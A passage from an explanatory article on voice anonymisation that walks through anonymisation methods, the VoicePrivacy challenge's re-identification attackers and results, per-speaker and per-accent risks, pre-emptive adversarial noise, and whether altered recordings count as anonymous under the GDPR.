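UAR = (R<sub>neutral</sub> + R<sub>sad</sub> + R<sub>angry</sub> + R<sub>happy</sub>) / 4

UAR weights each emotion equally, so a common emotion can't dominate the result. If 70 of 100 clips were neutral, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right 70% of the time, but its UAR would be (100 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or 25%, the same as guessing. A system that preserved emotion completely would score about 71%, which is the classifier's score on the original recordings, and one that erased it would score about 25%. The test uses ten actors and an automatic classifier, which may miss feelings that a listener would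 notice.

### Bending the formants

The simplest method needs no neural network or training data. It is named after the McAdams coefficient, a number that sound engineers use to change the timbre of synthetic music. Patino and colleagues apply the coefficient to speech.

1. The program cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames.
2. A standard analysis, linear predictive coding, splits each frame into a filter, which represents the resonances of the vocal tract, and a residual, which is everything left over, including the buzz of the vocal folds.
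3. The program expresses the frequency f of each resonance as an angle, φ = 2πf / f<sub>s</sub>, where f<sub>s</sub> is the number of audio samples per second. It then replaces φ with φ<sup>α</sup>, where α is the McAdams coefficient.
4. It combines the altered filter with the original residual and joins the frames together again.

At 16,000 samples per second, a resonance at 2,546 hertz has an angle of 1. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, it doesn't move. A resonance at 1,273 hertz has an angle of 0.5. With α at 0.8, this becomes 0.5<sup>0.8</sup>, or 0.574, which corresponds to about 1,460 hertz. The whole calculation reduces to

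f′ = 2,546 · (f / 2,546)<sup>α</sup>

and gives these results, in hertz:

| Original resonance | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 690 | 1,130 |
| 1,273 | 1,460 | 1,800 |
| 2,546 | 2,546 | 2,546 |
| 3,820 | 3,520 | 3,120 |

Every resonance moves towards 2,546 hertz, and a smaller α moves it further. Here the lowest formant rises by 38% and the highest falls by 8%, whereas a shorter vocal tract would raise all the formants by the same proportion. No human vocal tract would produce these uneven shifts, which is probably one reason why the speech sounds distorted. The method also doesn't aim at any other voice. It changes how the speaker sounds without mapping them to a pseudo-speaker, as *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) notes.

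If everybody uses the same α, anyone can undo the change by raising the angles to the power 1/α, which is 1.25 when α is 0.8. Patino and colleagues therefore draw α at random for each speaker, for example between 0.5 and 0.9. That makes reversal harder, but an attacker could still try all 41 values in steps of 0.01 and listen for the most natural result. According to *Long-Term Conversation Analysis* (2024), changing α for every utterance protects speakers strongly even when the attacker knows the system, while keeping one value for each speaker gives only modest protection.

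Because the residual is untouched, the converted speech keeps the original pitch, pauses and rhythm, and most of the accent. Someone who works with the speaker might well recognise the voice. Patino and colleagues consider pitch unimportant for fooling verification software, which rarely uses it, but accept that altering pitch may hide a speaker better from human listeners.

Speech recognition gets worse as α moves further from 1. The word error rate (WER) rose from 8.45% on the original recordings to 13.7% with α between 0.8 and 0.9, and to 45% with α between 0.5 and 0.9. Retraining the recogniser on speech altered in the same way reduced the 45% to 9.6%, so most of the words were still in the audio.

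### Replacing the speaker embedding

Most later systems have followed the approach of Fang and colleagues. Their system takes a recording and extracts an estimate of the speech sounds in each frame, the pitch curve, and an x-vector, which is a speaker embedding of 512 numbers. It replaces the x-vector with a different one and keeps the speech sounds and pitch unchanged. A vocoder, a network that generates audio from these features, then produces the new speech.

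Srivastava and colleagues built a version that creates the new x-vector from those of a large pool of outside speakers. It finds the 200 most distant from the original, picks 100 of these at random and averages them. Tomashenko and colleagues still include this version in their contest for comparison. The averaged x-vector belongs to no single person, which answers King's objection. Srivastava and colleagues also found that intelligibility dropped sharply when they averaged fewer voices.

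The random draw adds little variety. Two draws of 100 from the same 200 people have about 50 people in common. If any two people in the pool have a similarity of 0.3, as in the earlier example of blended voices, the two averages will have a similarity of 0.99. The speaker therefore gets nearly the same pseudo-speaker each time, and other speakers whose 200 most distant voices largely overlap with theirs get a similar one.

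*Anonymizing Speech with Generative Adversarial Networks to Preserve Speaker Privacy* (Meyer, Tilli and colleagues, 2022) measured how easy anonymised speakers are to tell apart, on a scale where zero means as easy as the originals. The averaging system from the 2020 contest scored between −9 and −12, so listeners could easily confuse the participants in a recorded meeting. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because Meyer and colleagues' own system scored close to zero when they fed it averaged embeddings, rescaled to avoid unnatural values. Srivastava and colleagues found that drawing from a crowded region of the pool, instead of the most distant one, held up better against an attacker who anonymises speech with the same system.

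A larger weakness is the assumption that the x-vector contains everything that identifies the speaker. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) tested the speech-sound features on their own and found that they identified speakers with an EER of 6.7%, close to the 3.7% for ordinary acoustic measurements. These features come from inside a speech recogniser, which is trained to recognise words but not to remove information about the speaker. Fang and colleagues reduced the leak by using the recogniser's final output, which gives only the probability of each speech sound, instead of the layer beneath it. When they averaged 100 random voices, this change raised the EER from 23% to 30%.

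The pitch curve also reveals something about the speaker's age and gender. Fang and colleagues kept it because it carries intonation, which can change the meaning of a sentence.

*Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization* (2023) found that the output voice differs from the one the system chose, and that the vocoder itself supplies much of the protection. This drift means that engineers can't fully control the voice their system produces. Panariello and colleagues add that an attacker can learn to reverse it.

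In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the word error rate (WER) rose moderately, from 4.15% to about 6.7%, with the most distant voices.

### Generating a speaker who does not exist

Averaged embeddings are unlike those of real people, so Meyer and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to produce more realistic ones. Its generator turns 16 random numbers into an embedding of 704 numbers, and its critic measures how far a batch of these differs from embeddings of real speakers. Training adjusts the generator until the difference is small. Each new set of random numbers then gives a new, plausible speaker.

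The new voice must also differ from the original. The system calculates the cosine distance between their embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity described earlier, and generates new embeddings until the distance exceeds 0.3. Of the pairs in the earlier example, it would reject (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are only 0.04 apart, and accept (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are 1 apart. The rule is lenient, since it allows a similarity of up to 0.7, and several genuine speakers scored less than that in the invented verification scores used earlier. But most random voices will be much further from the original than the rule requires.

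The rest of the system turns the original speech into a sequence of speech sounds and has a text-to-speech model read it in the generated voice. Anonymised speakers were about as easy to tell apart as the originals, with scores between −0.4 and 0.2. On audiobook readings, the speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 4.15% for the original speech to 5.9% for the anonymised speech. On a second collection, with many British and other accents, it fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. Meyer and colleagues think their system had removed some of the accent. That helps protect the speaker's identity, but it also removes part of how they talk, which would be a loss to someone who wanted to sound Glaswegian.

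Reading out the speech sounds alone would lose the melody of the original, so the system that Tomashenko and colleagues used in 2024 also copies the pitch, energy and duration of every speech sound. To stop these from identifying the speaker, it multiplies the pitch and energy of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4. A vowel at 200 hertz can end up anywhere from 120 to 280 hertz, and the next vowel will move by a different amount. The sentence tends to keep its broad shape because the random changes partly cancel out.

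The system leaves durations unchanged, so it preserves the speaker's rhythm. It loses much of the emotion, because the random numbers destroy details such as a tremble or a slow fall in pitch. The UAR for this design was no higher than 38%, compared with 71% for the original speech.

### Rounding off the speaker

Vector quantisation is meant to reduce the speaker information that leaks through the speech-sound features. *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?* (2022) describes a system that keeps a small dictionary of standard vectors, called prototypes, and replaces each vector it extracts from the speech with the nearest one.

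Suppose the prototype for "ah" is (1, 0) and the prototype for "ee" is (0, 1). One speaker's "ah" might be (0.9, 0.2) and another's (0.8, 0.1). Both are replaced by the nearest prototype, (1, 0), which removes the difference between the speakers. Because the recogniser is trained to tell speech sounds apart, including this step in training forces it to use its few prototypes for those distinctions. A smaller dictionary of prototypes removes more of the speaker's characteristics.

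Matching speech to prototypes can also remove distinctions that matter. *Anonymizing Speech* reports that the method works well on clean recordings, but that in noise the system often picks the wrong prototype, which degrades the words. King describes how speakers differ in how often their speech falls on each prototype, and some never use certain ones, so the pattern of choices can itself identify a person. A system called Privacy PORCUPINE tries to build a dictionary of prototypes that all speakers use in the same way.

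Quantising the speech sounds doesn't disguise pitch, which these systems usually extract separately. Panariello and colleagues report that adding random noise to the pitch curve improved protection and barely raised the word error rate on audiobook readings, from 4.5% to 4.6%. But the correlation between the original and anonymised pitch curves fell from 0.67 to 0.52, so some of the intonation was lost.

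Codec language models, which clone a voice from three seconds of audio, apply the same idea to the whole conversion. The system of Panariello and colleagues works in four steps.

1. An encoder turns the recording into semantic tokens, whole numbers from a dictionary of 10,000 that mostly represent what the person is saying.
2. The system picks a clip of another speaker at random. An audio codec has already turned this clip into acoustic tokens, which hold the sound of that speaker's voice.
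3. A language model receives both sets of tokens and predicts the acoustic tokens that would express the original words in the other speaker's voice.
4. The codec turns these into audio.

The system never uses the original speaker's acoustic tokens, so information about the speaker can leak only through the semantic tokens. It also receives no pitch curve, yet the pitch of its output correlated at about 0.7 with the original's, so the semantic tokens must carry intonation. The intonation makes the speech livelier, but it could also help an attacker identify the speaker.

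The system causes more word recognition errors than the others. The word error rate (WER) rose from 4.2% to 7.5% on audiobook readings and from 12.8% to 18.9% on the accented collection. Panariello and colleagues heard no obvious damage, but they suspect that the model copied poor recording conditions, along with the voice, from some of the clips.

Semantic tokens also discard much of the emotion. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding by feeding the codec model continuous features from a speech recogniser. It runs on live speech, as a phone call requires, and keeps emotion without any special training for it. Unrounded features revealed speakers' identities in earlier systems, so this approach depends on the rest of the model to remove the speaker's identity.

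### Transcribing speech and reading it out

The most thorough method is to transcribe the recording with a speech recogniser and have a text-to-speech system read the transcript in a new voice. None of the original sound reaches the output, so none of the speaker's pitch, rhythm or accent is left to analyse.

Voice conversion keeps the speaker's words. King notes that these also carry traces of identity, which conversion systems rarely try to remove. Someone who often says "at the end of the day" or uses the jargon of a small profession will still do so in the new voice.

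Johns Hopkins University entered a system of this kind in the 2024 contest. Its word error rate (WER) was 3.75%, compared with 1.85% for the unaltered speech. When the recogniser makes a mistake, the synthetic voice reads the wrong word fluently, so listeners hear no mumble or hesitation that might make them suspect an error. The unweighted average recall (UAR) for emotion fell to 30.6%, not far above guessing, and the classifier recognised almost none of the sad clips. Such recordings would be of little use to a crisis line that wanted to study how its callers felt.

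As a compromise, the same team tried a system that chose at random, for each utterance, between transcription and a second method, which replaces each slice of speech with the average of the four most similar slices from another person's recordings. The second method keeps far more emotion but hides the speaker less well. When the system used it for 40% of utterances, the UAR rose to 47% and the WER was about 3.2%. The average protection still looked strong, but someone who shares a single recording has a 40% chance of getting only the weaker protection.

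### Turning a cloning model into an anonymiser

Most of these systems need specialised parts that have to be trained. In August 2026, Muletta, Saaro and colleagues showed in *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* that an existing cloning model can anonymise speech without further training. They used XTTSv2, which had been trained on 27,000 hours of speech in several languages.

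When the model clones a voice, it receives a text and a sample of the target speaker. Muletta and colleagues give it the original recording as well, in the form of the model's own audio codes, so that it can follow the speaker's pitch and rhythm. The process runs like this:

1. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes the recording. A classifier judges the speaker's gender, and another network computes a speaker embedding.
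2. The system turns to a pool of ten audiobook readers of that language and gender. From each reader it takes the clip least similar to the original speaker, and joins the ten clips into one long sample.
3. XTTSv2 processes this sample as though it came from one person, which gives a composite pseudo-speaker.
4. The model combines the pseudo-speaker, the transcript and the original codes into new codes, and a vocoder turns them into speech.

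Muletta and colleagues noticed that the output sometimes slid back towards the original voice in the middle of an utterance, probably because the model was drawing too heavily on the original codes. They therefore run the result through the system again, up to four more times, and keep the version with the highest value of

H = 2 · (1 − WER) · (1 − S) / ((1 − WER) + (1 − S))

where S is the similarity between the anonymised voice and the original. H is a harmonic mean, which is high only when both parts are high. With invented figures, it works like this:

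| Pass | WER | Similarity to original | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Third | 10% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Fifth | 30% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

In the first version the words are clear but the speaker is too recognisable, and the fifth hides the speaker but makes the words less clear, so the system would keep the third. In the real tests it kept the first version for about 20% of utterances and the fifth for 25%.

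Muletta and colleagues tested seven European languages on two collections. Common Voice consists of recordings that volunteers made on their own phones and laptops, often with background noise, and Multilingual LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings. They compared their system with two existing anonymisers, SALT and a multilingual system that uses generated embeddings. These are the averages over the seven languages:

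| System | EER, Common Voice | EER, audiobooks | WER, Common Voice | WER, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTSv2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 16% | 16% |
| Multilingual system | 0.46 | 0.44 | 27% | 17% |
| SALT | 0.37 | 0.30 | 26% | 13% |

An EER of 0.50 would mean that the verification software did no better than chance. The new system clearly preserved more words only on the noisy recordings, and SALT preserved more on the audiobooks. A WER of 16% is about one error for every six words, though some of those errors would occur on the original recordings too. On Common Voice, the new system's WER was 7% in Dutch and 28% in English.

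Nine fluent English speakers then compared 30 anonymised audiobook clips from each system with the originals, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). All three systems made the speech sound worse, with average ratings of −0.90 for XTTSv2, −1.00 for SALT and −1.85 for the multilingual system. The ratings varied so widely that the small gap between XTTSv2 and SALT could be due to chance. Nobody tested whether the anonymised speech kept the emotion of the original.

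The pool probably makes many anonymised speakers sound alike. Every Dutch woman, for example, gets a pseudo-speaker built from the same ten readers. The similarity makes it harder to trace any one speaker, but also harder to follow a conversation between two of them. Muletta and colleagues did not measure how easily listeners could tell the anonymised speakers apart.

The EERs probably overstate how well the system hides speakers. Embeddings from one kind of network helped to choose the ten readers, their clips and the best pass, and the same kind of network then tested whether the voices matched. A different network might detect traces of the original speaker that this one missed. Muletta and colleagues also leave to future work any test against informed attackers, who know how the system works and adapt to it. In March, *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko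 and colleagues, 2026) had set out a harder test of this kind, with an attacker trained on large amounts of converted and anonymised speech.

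## How well anonymised voices resist identification

Whether a disguised voice is anonymous depends on who is trying to identify it. If a nurse describes conditions at her hospital on the radio and the producer disguises her voice with a voice conversion system, most listeners will not know who she is. A colleague might still recognise the way she pauses, and a manager with recordings of every nurse's phone calls might identify her by using software to compare them with the broadcast. An equal error rate (EER) for anonymised speech therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

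### Three attackers

The VoicePrivacy Challenge has used three kinds of attacker since it began in 2020. Each has real recordings of some candidate speakers and wants to know which of them is speaking in an anonymised recording. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, describe what each one does:

- The ignorant attacker compares the candidates' real recordings directly with the anonymised one.
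- The lazy-informed attacker has the anonymisation system, though not its exact settings, and runs the candidates' recordings through it before comparing them.
- The semi-informed attacker also anonymises a large collection of other people's speech and retrains the verification network on it.

Even the semi-informed attacker doesn't know which pseudo-speaker the system chose for each utterance. Bakari and colleagues ran all three attacks on systems the contest's organisers supplied in 2024, using the organisers' verification network. The EER for unaltered speech was 4.6%.

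| System | Ignorant | Lazy-informed | Semi-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated voices | 47.4% | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| Codec language model | 47.8% | 49.5% | 30.3% |
| Prototypes | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.3% |

The lazy-informed attacker does little better than the ignorant one. The systems choose a new pseudo-speaker for every utterance, so anonymising a candidate's recording produces another unrelated voice. Retraining the network on anonymised speech works much better. In the 2024 contest, the network trained on 104,014 anonymised utterances by 921 people, labelled with their real identities, so it could learn to ignore the substitute voice and use whatever else distinguished the speakers.

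An attacker could realistically have the system, because the organisers publish the code for all three systems. But every attacker in the table is software. The contest collected listeners' judgements on privacy in 2020 and 2022 but not in 2024, so its newer scores don't show whether the nurse's colleague would recognise her.

### The 2024 contest

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in the 2024 contest. Tomashenko and colleagues defined four privacy categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% against the semi-informed attacker, and ranked the systems in each category by how well they preserved words and emotion. Twenty-eight systems reached the 10% category, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and six reached 40%, though two of those six broke the contest's rules.

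The table lists some of the strongest entries. It gives the EER for privacy, the word error rate (WER), and the unweighted average recall (UAR) for emotion, where guessing scores 25%.

| Entry | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| LongYuan, a blend of several speakers' recordings | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| NPU-NTU, a neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Johns Hopkins, a random mixture of two methods | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
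| Johns Hopkins, transcription and synthesis | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |

All of these systems preserved the words well, and the main trade-off was between privacy and emotion. The transcription system hid the speaker almost perfectly but erased most of the emotion. Sadness was the hardest emotion to preserve. The classifier recognised almost no sad clips from five systems, and for some others it recognised 80% to 94% of the happy clips but fewer than half of the sad ones.

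NPU-NTU appeared to offer the best compromise, since it reached the top privacy category and still kept most of the emotion. However, it was one of the entries that broke the rules. The team did not anonymise the attacker's training data in the same way as the test recordings, as required, which can weaken the attacker and make the EER too high.

### The Attacker Challenge

The organisers then invited other researchers to attack seven systems, three of their own and four from the contest. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, gave entrants the anonymised recordings, the candidates' original and anonymised speech, training data and a description of each system. Eleven teams sent in 55 sets of results. The best attacks cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or by 25% to 44% of its original value. The organisers concluded that the contest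 had overestimated privacy, but that the best systems still gave "moderate protection", with EERs above 25%. (Their later report on the 2024 contest is inconsistent about this, giving 20% or more for all seven systems in one passage and less than 20% for four of them in another.)

One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems. The team started with a network that already recognised ordinary speakers well and adapted it to anonymised speech by training a small number of extra weights. The organisers' attacker was trained only on one system's anonymised output, so it probably worked less well on speakers outside its training data.

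The first scores also depended on a fixed network with untuned settings. Bakari and colleagues found that it did not train properly, so they lowered its learning rate and doubled the length of training. They then replaced it with WavLM, a larger network already trained on 94,000 hours of speech. Against this attacker, the EER fell from 34.3% to 22.5% for the prototype system and from 40.9% to 22.8% for the Johns Hopkins mixture. Six of the seven systems ended up between 14.5% and 24.1%, below the level the organisers had called moderate.

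Developers have a conflict of interest because they usually train the attacker that tests their anonymiser, and a badly trained attacker makes the anonymiser look good. An equal error rate (EER) near 50% can mean that the voice retains no information identifying the speaker, or only that the attacker failed to find it.

### What an EER of 25% means

The contest's English test has 1,496 anonymised utterances. The attacker compares each one with every candidate of the same gender, either 16 women or 13 men. This gives 997 pairs in which both recordings come from the same speaker and 20,653 in which they don't. At an EER of 25%, the attacker accepts 75% of the first group and 25% of the second:

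0.75 × 997 ≈ 748 correct matches

0.25 × 20,653 ≈ 5,163 false matches

The attacker therefore claims about 5,911 matches, of which 748, or roughly one in eight, are correct. A pair picked at random would be a match about one time in 22. Even on unaltered speech, with an EER of 4.6%, the same calculation gives 951 correct matches and 950 false ones, because non-matching pairs far outnumber matching ones.

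The result is poor evidence for accusing anybody, but it could provide a useful shortlist. For an utterance by one of the 16 enrolled women, the attacker would pick out four or five candidates on average, and the real speaker would be among them three times out of four. If the manager also knows who was on duty during the events in the broadcast, that may narrow the list to one name.

In general, a claimed match at this threshold multiplies the odds that two recordings share a speaker by

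(1 − EER) / EER

which is 3 at an EER of 25%, 1.5 at 40% and 1.08 at 48%. But an attacker doesn't have to use this threshold. A manager who only wants to accuse someone when the evidence is strong can look at the few pairs with the highest scores, and a journalist's enemy with time to check every lead can accept many more false matches.

### Rhythm, accent and words

Most anonymisation systems replace the speaker embedding but keep much of the rest of the speech. Bakari and colleagues tested how well speakers can be identified from what remains. They converted each of over a million celebrity clips into the voice of one of 99 other people, chosen at random, and kept the original timing. They then trained a network to identify the original speakers. Because the converted voices were misleading, the network had to rely mainly on habits such as rhythm, accent and speaking style.

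This network was worse than a normal one at recognising unaltered speech, with an EER of 7.8% against 0.4%. It was better on anonymised speech, as long as neither network had been retrained for the system under attack. In the lazy-informed attack on the codec system, its EER was 32%, compared with 44.5% for the normal network. After retraining on anonymised speech, the two did about equally well, at 14.8% and 14.5%. Bakari and colleagues infer that a retrained attacker learns to use these habits by itself. They can't be sure that the conversion removed every trace of the original voice, or say how much each habit contributes.

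How long a speaker holds each speech sound is one such habit. Tomashenko and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers identified anonymised speakers from these durations and how they change with the neighbouring sounds. The generated-voice system leaves the durations unchanged.

The words people say can also identify them. One entry to the Attacker Challenge learned only from text, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, cite research showing that the vocabulary in the contest's recordings is distinctive enough to reveal the speakers after anonymisation. Spontaneous speech leaked less this way. The contest uses audiobooks, and a narrator who reads several passages from one novel will keep repeating its characters' names, so attackers may sometimes be recognising the book rather than the voice.

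Removing these clues also removes information that some recipients need. If a system evened out everyone's rhythm and accent, for example, a researcher could not use the recordings to study hesitation in patients' speech. Bakari and colleagues expect that engineers can still remove some clues that recipients don't need.

### The 2026 attacker

Miao and colleagues build the stronger attacker for the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge by combining WavLM with the older verification network, training it on about 9,000 hours of speech from several voice conversion systems, and then adapting it to each anonymiser. They also add male-female pairs, which increases the number of different-speaker pairs from 20,653 to 40,807. They include these pairs because an attacker may not know whether the system has changed the speaker's gender.

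The new attacker lowers the scores of the organisers' own systems considerably:

| System | 2024 attacker | Bakari and colleagues | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated voices | 27.3% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| Codec language model | 30.3% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Prototypes | 34.3% | 22.5% | 21.3% |

Speakers of different genders are easier to tell apart if the system preserves gender, so including mixed-gender pairs could by itself have lowered the equal error rate (EER). But Bakari and colleagues got similar figures without those pairs, which suggests that the stronger attacker accounts for most of the fall.

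The McAdams method, which shifts the formants without a neural network, gave speakers almost no protection against this attacker, even with a new random setting for each utterance. Its EER was 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for unaltered speech, and it raised the word error rate from 1.8% to 10%.

A new multilingual track covers French, Spanish, English and German. One of the organisers' systems for it transcribes the speech and reads it out in a generated voice, without copying the original pitch or timing. Its EER was between 45% and 48% in French, Spanish and German but only 23% in English. Almost none of the original sound can reach the output, so the attacker in English probably identified speakers by their words or by the errors the recogniser makes with them. The system also got about one word in five wrong on average, and the emotion classifier did no better than guessing.

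Entrants had until 30 June to submit their results for a workshop held with the Interspeech conference in Sydney. The baseline figures show that the test is now harder to pass. An entry that reached the 30% category in 2024 might not reach 20% under the new attacker.

### Risks that an average hides

Two systems with the same EER can expose individuals to very different risks, so researchers have begun to measure those risks directly.

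Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, compared each anonymised recording with 40 possible speakers, ranked them by similarity and recorded where the real speaker came. With perfect protection, the real speaker would come first 1 time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. If this happens with probability p among N candidates, the information that first place gives the attacker, in bits, is

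log<sub>2</sub>(N · p)

so one bit means that the attacker's best guess is right twice as often as chance. These are the results against a retrained attacker:

| System | EER | Real speaker ranked first | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins mixture | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.88 bits |
| USTC-PolyU, which matches the emotion of the original | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.96 bits |
| Prototypes | 34.3% | 7.6% | 1.60 bits |
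| NPU-NTU | 40.8% | 69.4% | 4.79 bits |

USTC-PolyU had an EER close to 40%, but the attacker's first choice was right almost twice as often as a guess. The system's owner might reasonably call this good protection for one caller among 40. Over 10,000 recordings, however, an attacker who always named the top candidate would be right about 490 times, compared with 250 expected from guessing. The test also used the weaker verification network, from 2024.

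The Johns Hopkins and NPU-NTU systems had nearly the same EER, but the attacker named the right person 5% of the time with the Johns Hopkins system and 69% with the NPU-NTU system. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the NPU-NTU team had resynthesised the candidates' recordings in the original voices instead of anonymising them. The attacker in the contest would then have done badly because it was comparing two sets of recordings that had been processed differently. Bakari and colleagues' figures support this suspicion. With the organisers' network, the EER for the NPU-NTU system was 36% for the ignorant attacker and 41% for the semi-informed one, and more information should not make an attacker worse. But if the suspicion is right, the 69% also partly measures the faulty files, so neither it nor the contest EER shows how well the system would work when set up correctly.

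Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, looked for people whose voices are always easy or always hard to hide. They tested 4,949 volunteers from the Common Voice collection in 18 set-ups, which combined two anonymisers, three attackers and one, three or five utterances per person. An attack succeeded when the real speaker scored higher than every other candidate, in pools of 21 to 22,024 people. For each set-up, the researchers listed the quarter of speakers easiest to link to their real recordings and the quarter hardest to link.

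Only five speakers were on the easy list every time, and 166 were on the hard list every time. But 87% were on the easy list at least once, and 92% were on the hard list at least once. So testing a person's voice on one system doesn't show that it is safe with another.

For most speakers, the attacker failed to make the link in nearly every attempt with one utterance, but succeeded every time with five. The attacker has to know that the five utterances come from the same person, but anyone who hears a phone call or an interview knows that. Giving each utterance a new pseudo-speaker doesn't help if all the utterances arrive in one file. The EERs from the contests, which test one utterance at a time, therefore overstate the protection for a ten-minute interview.

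Anonymisation also protects some groups of speakers better than others. In the 2024 contest, one system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, and another had 24% for women and 37% for men. To compare groups more fairly, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier built VoxAnon from clips of celebrities, with equal shares of men and women and nearly equal shares of four age groups and four accents. American speakers were the easiest to identify in 10 of 12 combinations of attacker and anonymiser. In the worst case, with the codec system, the EER was 14.6% for Americans and 26.8% for Australians. Each accent had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the accent pattern was more consistent than any for age or gender.

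VoxAnon also suggests that audiobook tests may exaggerate the risk of identification. It takes each speaker's test and reference clips from different videos, as a real attacker might have to. An attacker of the type used in the 2026 contest, trained on VoxAnon, had an EER of 28% against the generated-voice system, compared with 17% on audiobooks. Someone recorded in a noisy café may be harder to identify than a narrator in a quiet room.

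### Protecting the reference recordings

All of these attacks need real recordings of the candidates. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose that people protect those recordings too, for example before posting a video.

The method exploits the fact that a semi-informed attacker runs the reference recordings through the anonymiser. Both systems tested round each short slice of speech to the nearest entry in a fixed list, as described earlier for prototypes. A program adds faint noise to the recording and adjusts it, up to 700 times, until at least 95% of the slices land on a different entry. The recording still sounds almost the same to people, but the anonymiser turns it into largely unintelligible speech, which is useless for comparison.

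Against the 2026 attacker, the noise raised the EER from 14% to 45% for the codec system and from 21% to 47% for the prototype system. It had little effect on speech recognition accuracy for recordings protected for the prototype system, but reduced accuracy more for those protected for the codec system. With unlimited noise, one recogniser got 30% of the words wrong in the codec recordings and another got only 7% wrong. Limiting the noise reduced these errors while keeping the EER near 45%.

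Attackers can try to clean the recordings. Most cleaning methods that Panariello and colleagues tried left the EER at 20% or more, but a diffusion model trained to remove this kind of noise undid nearly all the protection unless the noise was unlimited. An attacker might also avoid the problem by comparing real reference recordings directly with anonymised ones. Bakari and colleagues' network for rhythm and style reached an EER of 28% this way against the codec system, after training on converted audiobooks. Nobody has tested that attack on protected recordings, but noise that barely changes how a person sounds may not stop it.

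The defence also has to be planned in advance, because the noise works against a particular anonymiser and the speaker has to know which one will process their anonymous speech. It does nothing for clips that are already online or that other people post. It suits an organisation better than an individual. A hospital that publishes interviews with its staff, for instance, could add the noise to every recording, which would make it harder for outsiders to identify a nurse who later speaks anonymously. It would not protect her from the hospital, which has the originals.

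### Anonymous or pseudonymous in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to truly anonymous information. Whether information is anonymous depends on the means that anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, taking into account factors such as cost and the available technology. Pseudonymised data, which someone can link back to a person using additional information kept separately, remain personal data for whoever has that information. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

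No equal error rate (EER) marks the point at which a voice counts as anonymous. Tomashenko and colleagues refer to 2014 guidance from European data protection regulators, which sets three tests: whether someone can isolate one person's records in a collection (singling out), connect records about the same person (linkability), or deduce something about a person (inference). The EER doesn't measure any of these directly. A study they cite measured the first two and found greater risks than the EER suggested. Dufour and colleagues used that study's linkability measure and found that most speakers became linkable after five utterances.

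If a call centre alters its customers' voices but keeps the original recordings, the altered ones are at best pseudonymous to the call centre, however good the conversion is. The same is true when a system lets an authorised person restore the original voice, which Tomashenko and colleagues describe as useful for criminal investigations.

It is less clear whether the recordings are anonymous for a company that receives only the altered versions. A contract that forbids attempts at identification, strict access controls and a lack of reference recordings all make identification less likely. But a call usually contains far more than five utterances, and often the customer's name or address, which voice conversion leaves in place. The company would need to deal with those details too before it could plausibly call the recordings anonymous.

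Publishing the recordings is the hardest case, because anyone can then try to identify who is talking, including people who already have samples of the speakers' voices. With EERs of 14% to 23% for single utterances, it would be hard to justify calling a public collection of interviews "anonymous" after altering them with the organisers' systems. The term would fit better for a set of short commands, such as "turn on the lights", if a developer transcribed them, had a synthetic voice read them out, published the result and deleted the originals.

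Keeping emotion in a recording complicates the test for inference. Tomashenko and colleagues consider the practice generally compatible with the GDPR, provided nobody can link the emotion to a person and it reveals no sensitive information about health. A crisis line could hardly meet the second condition, because it would be analysing its calls to learn about the callers' mental state.

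## Choosing and using anonymised voices

A fraudster needs about three seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice. Anonymisation helps when it keeps such samples out of reach. If a radio station converts a speaker's voice before broadcasting an interview, anyone who clones the voice in the broadcast copies the pseudo-speaker's voice rather than the speaker's. A university can protect its volunteers in the same way when it shares recordings with other researchers, and a company can protect callers in case somebody steals its call archive.

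Anonymisation can't remove recordings that are already public. Carol Marin, one of the journalists suing Google, has been on air for five decades, so anonymising her next interview would not protect her voice. People with few recordings online have the most to gain, but a single unaltered birthday video could undo the benefit. Anonymisation also doesn't stop a fraudster who already has a sample, so anyone who receives a suspicious call still needs to hang up and ring back.

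Researchers seem to worry about cloning more than the public does. Meyer and Vu (2025), in *Use Cases for Voice Anonymization*, analysed 110 research papers and asked 145 people from 24 countries when and why they would want anonymised speech. Protection against attacks that imitate a voice, usually by cloning it, appeared in 35% of the papers, while 9% of the participants mentioned cloning or the use of their voice to train models. Half of the participants wanted to stay anonymous, and 27% mentioned safety, including protection from retaliation. They most often named legal situations, such as a witness giving a statement (33%).

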